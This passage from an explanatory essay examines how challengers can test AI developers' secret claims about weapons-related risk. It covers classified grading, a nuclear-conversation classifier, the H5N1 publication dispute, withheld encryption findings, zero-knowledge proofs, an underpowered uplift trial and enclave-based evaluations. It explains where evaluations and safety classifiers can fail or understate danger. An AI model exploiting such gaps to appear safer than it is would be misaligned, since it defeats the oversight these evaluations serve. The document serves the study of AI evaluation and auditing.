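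The results of such a test can be secret even from the developer. To grade an answer about weapon design, an official must compare it with classified facts. Telling the company which paragraph was right would confirm a secret to people without clearances, much as the government's sworn statements confirmed Howard Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb. The official may be able to tell the company only that the model needs better safeguards. A court order against the developer would then be of little use to a challenger, because the developer would not have the evidence. The challenger would have to seek it from the government, probably through a stand-in with a security clearance.

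Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic's *nuclear safeguards for ai* explains that the company wrote hundreds of these prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the right labels, and the two sides then improved the classifier and repeated the process. A challenger could propose prompts in the same way, but artificial prompts may be easier to sort than real ones from someone hiding their purpose.

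### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's to *Science*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board could give advice but had no legal power over publication.

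Eight board members received the manuscripts by FedEx in October, with instructions to protect them and destroy them afterwards. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the group soon grew to all 22 voting members and about two dozen others, who studied the papers for more than five weeks. They advised the journals to publish the conclusions but remove details that would let someone recreate the virus.

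Some scientists needed those details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu, for instance, could use them to look for the same mutations in wild strains. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals agreed in principle to cut the details from the papers if the government set up a way to send the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. The US government replied that it was working on one, according to a National Academies timeline.

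It never built this channel. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that it was impractical. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, and at the end of March the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. NSABB (2012) gives its reasons. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

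The NSABB gave two scientific reasons for the reversal. The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than members had first thought, and new evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. The board also stressed that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely. But one member, Ken Berns, gave a more practical explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*, which was that there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them and no agency was willing to take on the job.

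If Berns was right, the board's choice was partly between publishing everything and withholding the details even from people who could use them to protect the public. Sharing the details only with those people would have been much easier to defend if someone had already decided who would run the channel, which foreign scientists would qualify and what would happen if one of them leaked the information. The NRC could give Edwin Lyman a guard plan because a law, a background check and a set of storage rules were in place before he asked.

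The board still wanted the government to "expeditiously develop" controlled access for later cases, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". Researchers are still working on controlled access, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for data that could give AI models dangerous biological abilities.

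### What Britain's confirmation adds

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice over the encryption weaknesses they announced in December 2026, and this time they published almost nothing. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, describe the attacks or give the exact dates of discovery. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

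Two days before the companies spoke, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), answered journalists' questions about a warning from the US National Security Agency. He confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, say who made the discovery, or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer.

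An outsider can conclude that the companies probably did not invent or badly misunderstand their findings. The NCSC has no obvious reason to advertise American AI models, and it would embarrass itself by endorsing a mistake. The companies later said that the US warning referred to their discoveries, which connects Whitehouse's remarks to those discoveries.

But an outsider can't conclude that British experts repeated the work. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse's published remarks do not describe how anyone checked it. An outsider also can't test the assurance that there is no immediate threat, since that depends on which algorithms are weak and how much an attack would cost. The NCSC did not change its timetable, under which the most important systems are due to switch by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their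 own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Nobody without the secret evidence can tell whether the companies are overcautious, the NCSC is too slow, or their systems face different risks.

### Proving a secret finding

Earlier in the year, Google had also withheld an attack on encryption, but it published a proof that outsiders could check. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other systems, and they estimated that it would need about a tenth of the resources of the best earlier design. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents that estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, the method that FlashProve uses to show which model gave an answer.

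The secret was a circuit, a list of operations for the central step of the attack. Google wrote a public program that ran the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, checked the results and counted the operations. It then published a proof that the program had accepted a circuit of the stated size. A circuit that was wrong on one input in a thousand would pass all the checks only about once in 8,000 attempts. Google also published the circuit's hash and used the circuit to generate the random inputs, which made it hard for Google to pick easy ones.

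Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that the checking program had bugs. The firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Google's original program accepted a forged proof of a circuit that supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still held, but the case shows that a challenger needs to examine the checking program as well as the proof. For proofs about mathematics, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) adds that a human expert often has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

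The secret also did not last long, because André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that need similar resources about two months after Google's paper. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, had expected outsiders to work it out because his team's earlier papers contained the main idea. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) now favors open publication. He argues that when someone announces a secret solution, more people work on the problem and know that it can be solved, and criminals or hostile governments learn whom to threaten for the solution.

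Those arguments apply to the December announcement too, although Anthropic and OpenAI revealed less to rivals by not naming the algorithms. Even a short delay can help if it gives defenders time to replace a weak system. Google's method would not work for biology as it stands, because it relies on a computer to check that a circuit gives the right answer, and no program can reliably check whether a recipe for a pathogen would work in a laboratory.

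### What a challenger can contest without the recipe

Most claims about weapons tests also depend on ordinary choices about method, and a challenger can examine these without seeing a dangerous answer.

| Part of the claim | What the developer could disclose | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Kind of task, time allowed, tools, whether filters were on | Participants had three hours, but a real attacker would have months |
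| Sample size | Number of people, questions and attempts | Too few people to detect a large effect |
| Scoring | Pass mark, number of graders, how often they agreed | The developer chose the pass mark after seeing the results |
| Comparison group | Participants' experience and what they could use | The comparison group used an older AI model, which hid the help that both models gave |
| Conclusion | The danger threshold and the reasoning | The test covered one step of making a weapon, but the claim covers all of them |

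A developer may object that even these facts reveal something, such as which step of a process it considers hardest. The developer could describe that step as "a laboratory procedure" and still publish the numbers.

### A trial that was too small

Suppose a developer recruits 20 biology students to test whether its model helps people plan a hazardous procedure. Ten may use only the internet, and the other ten may use the internet and the model. Experts grade each plan pass or fail. Two students pass without the model, and five pass with it. The developer publishes these figures, keeps the plans secret and announces that the model gave "no significant help".

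The developer is right in a narrow statistical sense. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 35% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%.

But the pass rate rose from 20% to 50%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 60, so the model could give an attacker no help or a great deal.

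The challenger can also calculate how likely the trial was to detect a real danger. Suppose the model truly raises the pass rate from 20% to 50%, a large effect. A trial with ten people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 13% of the time. The developer would need about 45 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

A trial in which nobody passes can mislead readers in the same way. If ten people use the model and all fail, the true pass rate could still be as high as 26%, because that rate would produce ten failures about one time in 20.

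The challenger has now refuted the claim using four numbers, without reading any of the plans. That doesn't prove the model dangerous, and the developer might have better evidence from other tests. But the developer should withdraw the words "no significant help" and admit that the trial was too small to tell whether the model helped. Before its next trial, it could announce the smallest increase that would worry it, then recruit enough people to rule that increase out. Large trials are expensive. A developer may also not want to train 90 people in a hazardous subject, so it could use a harmless procedure that requires similar skills.

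A challenger cannot tell from the numbers whether the experts graded the plans correctly. A grader might fail a plan because it omits one step, even though any chemist could fill the gap. To catch this, someone has to read the answers, and that person should have a clearance or a similar background check. A cleared specialist chosen by the challenger could regrade 50 randomly selected answers and report only how many grades were wrong. If 10% of the grades were wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong grade.

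### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

A challenger may want to run a new test instead of criticizing an old one. Test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous, and the AI developer may not be allowed to read them. Confidential computing offers a way to test a secret model with secret questions, and the technique's developers have tried this twice.

The 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute used a public model and five rows of public test data in place of a secret model and secret data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent waiting for the computers. The trial showed that two organizations could agree on a joint test, but five public questions could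 not reveal much about any model's safety.

Google's 2026 pilot involved real secrets. The questions came from an MLCommons reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards as well as cyberattacks. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used them to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluator receives only overall scores in the basic design, but Trask and colleagues write that in this pilot AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Google could not see those answers, according to OpenMined.

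The pilot therefore suggests how an agency such as the NNSA could test a model without revealing its questions to the developer or taking the weights. But neither Trask and colleagues' paper nor Isaac and colleagues' announcement gives the model's scores, so the public knows that the method worked but not whether the model gave dangerous answers.

The security also fell short of the full design. Google could not rewrite all its software from openly available parts, so AVERI, which Google had told about this limit, agreed to proceed without inspecting everything that ran alongside its questions. Google's own services checked and signed the certificate identifying the software, and outsiders could not rebuild one part of the system to confirm that it matched the published source. A cooperative evaluator may accept these gaps, but a challenger that accuses Google of hiding something probably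 would not.

An enclave also doesn't protect the public from a challenger's expert who decrypts a correct recipe and remembers it. The two sides could instead let a program inside the enclave grade the answers and release only the totals, for example "14 dangerous answers out of 200". They would first have to test the program on harmless questions. A program that missed an unusual but workable recipe would make the model look safer than it was.
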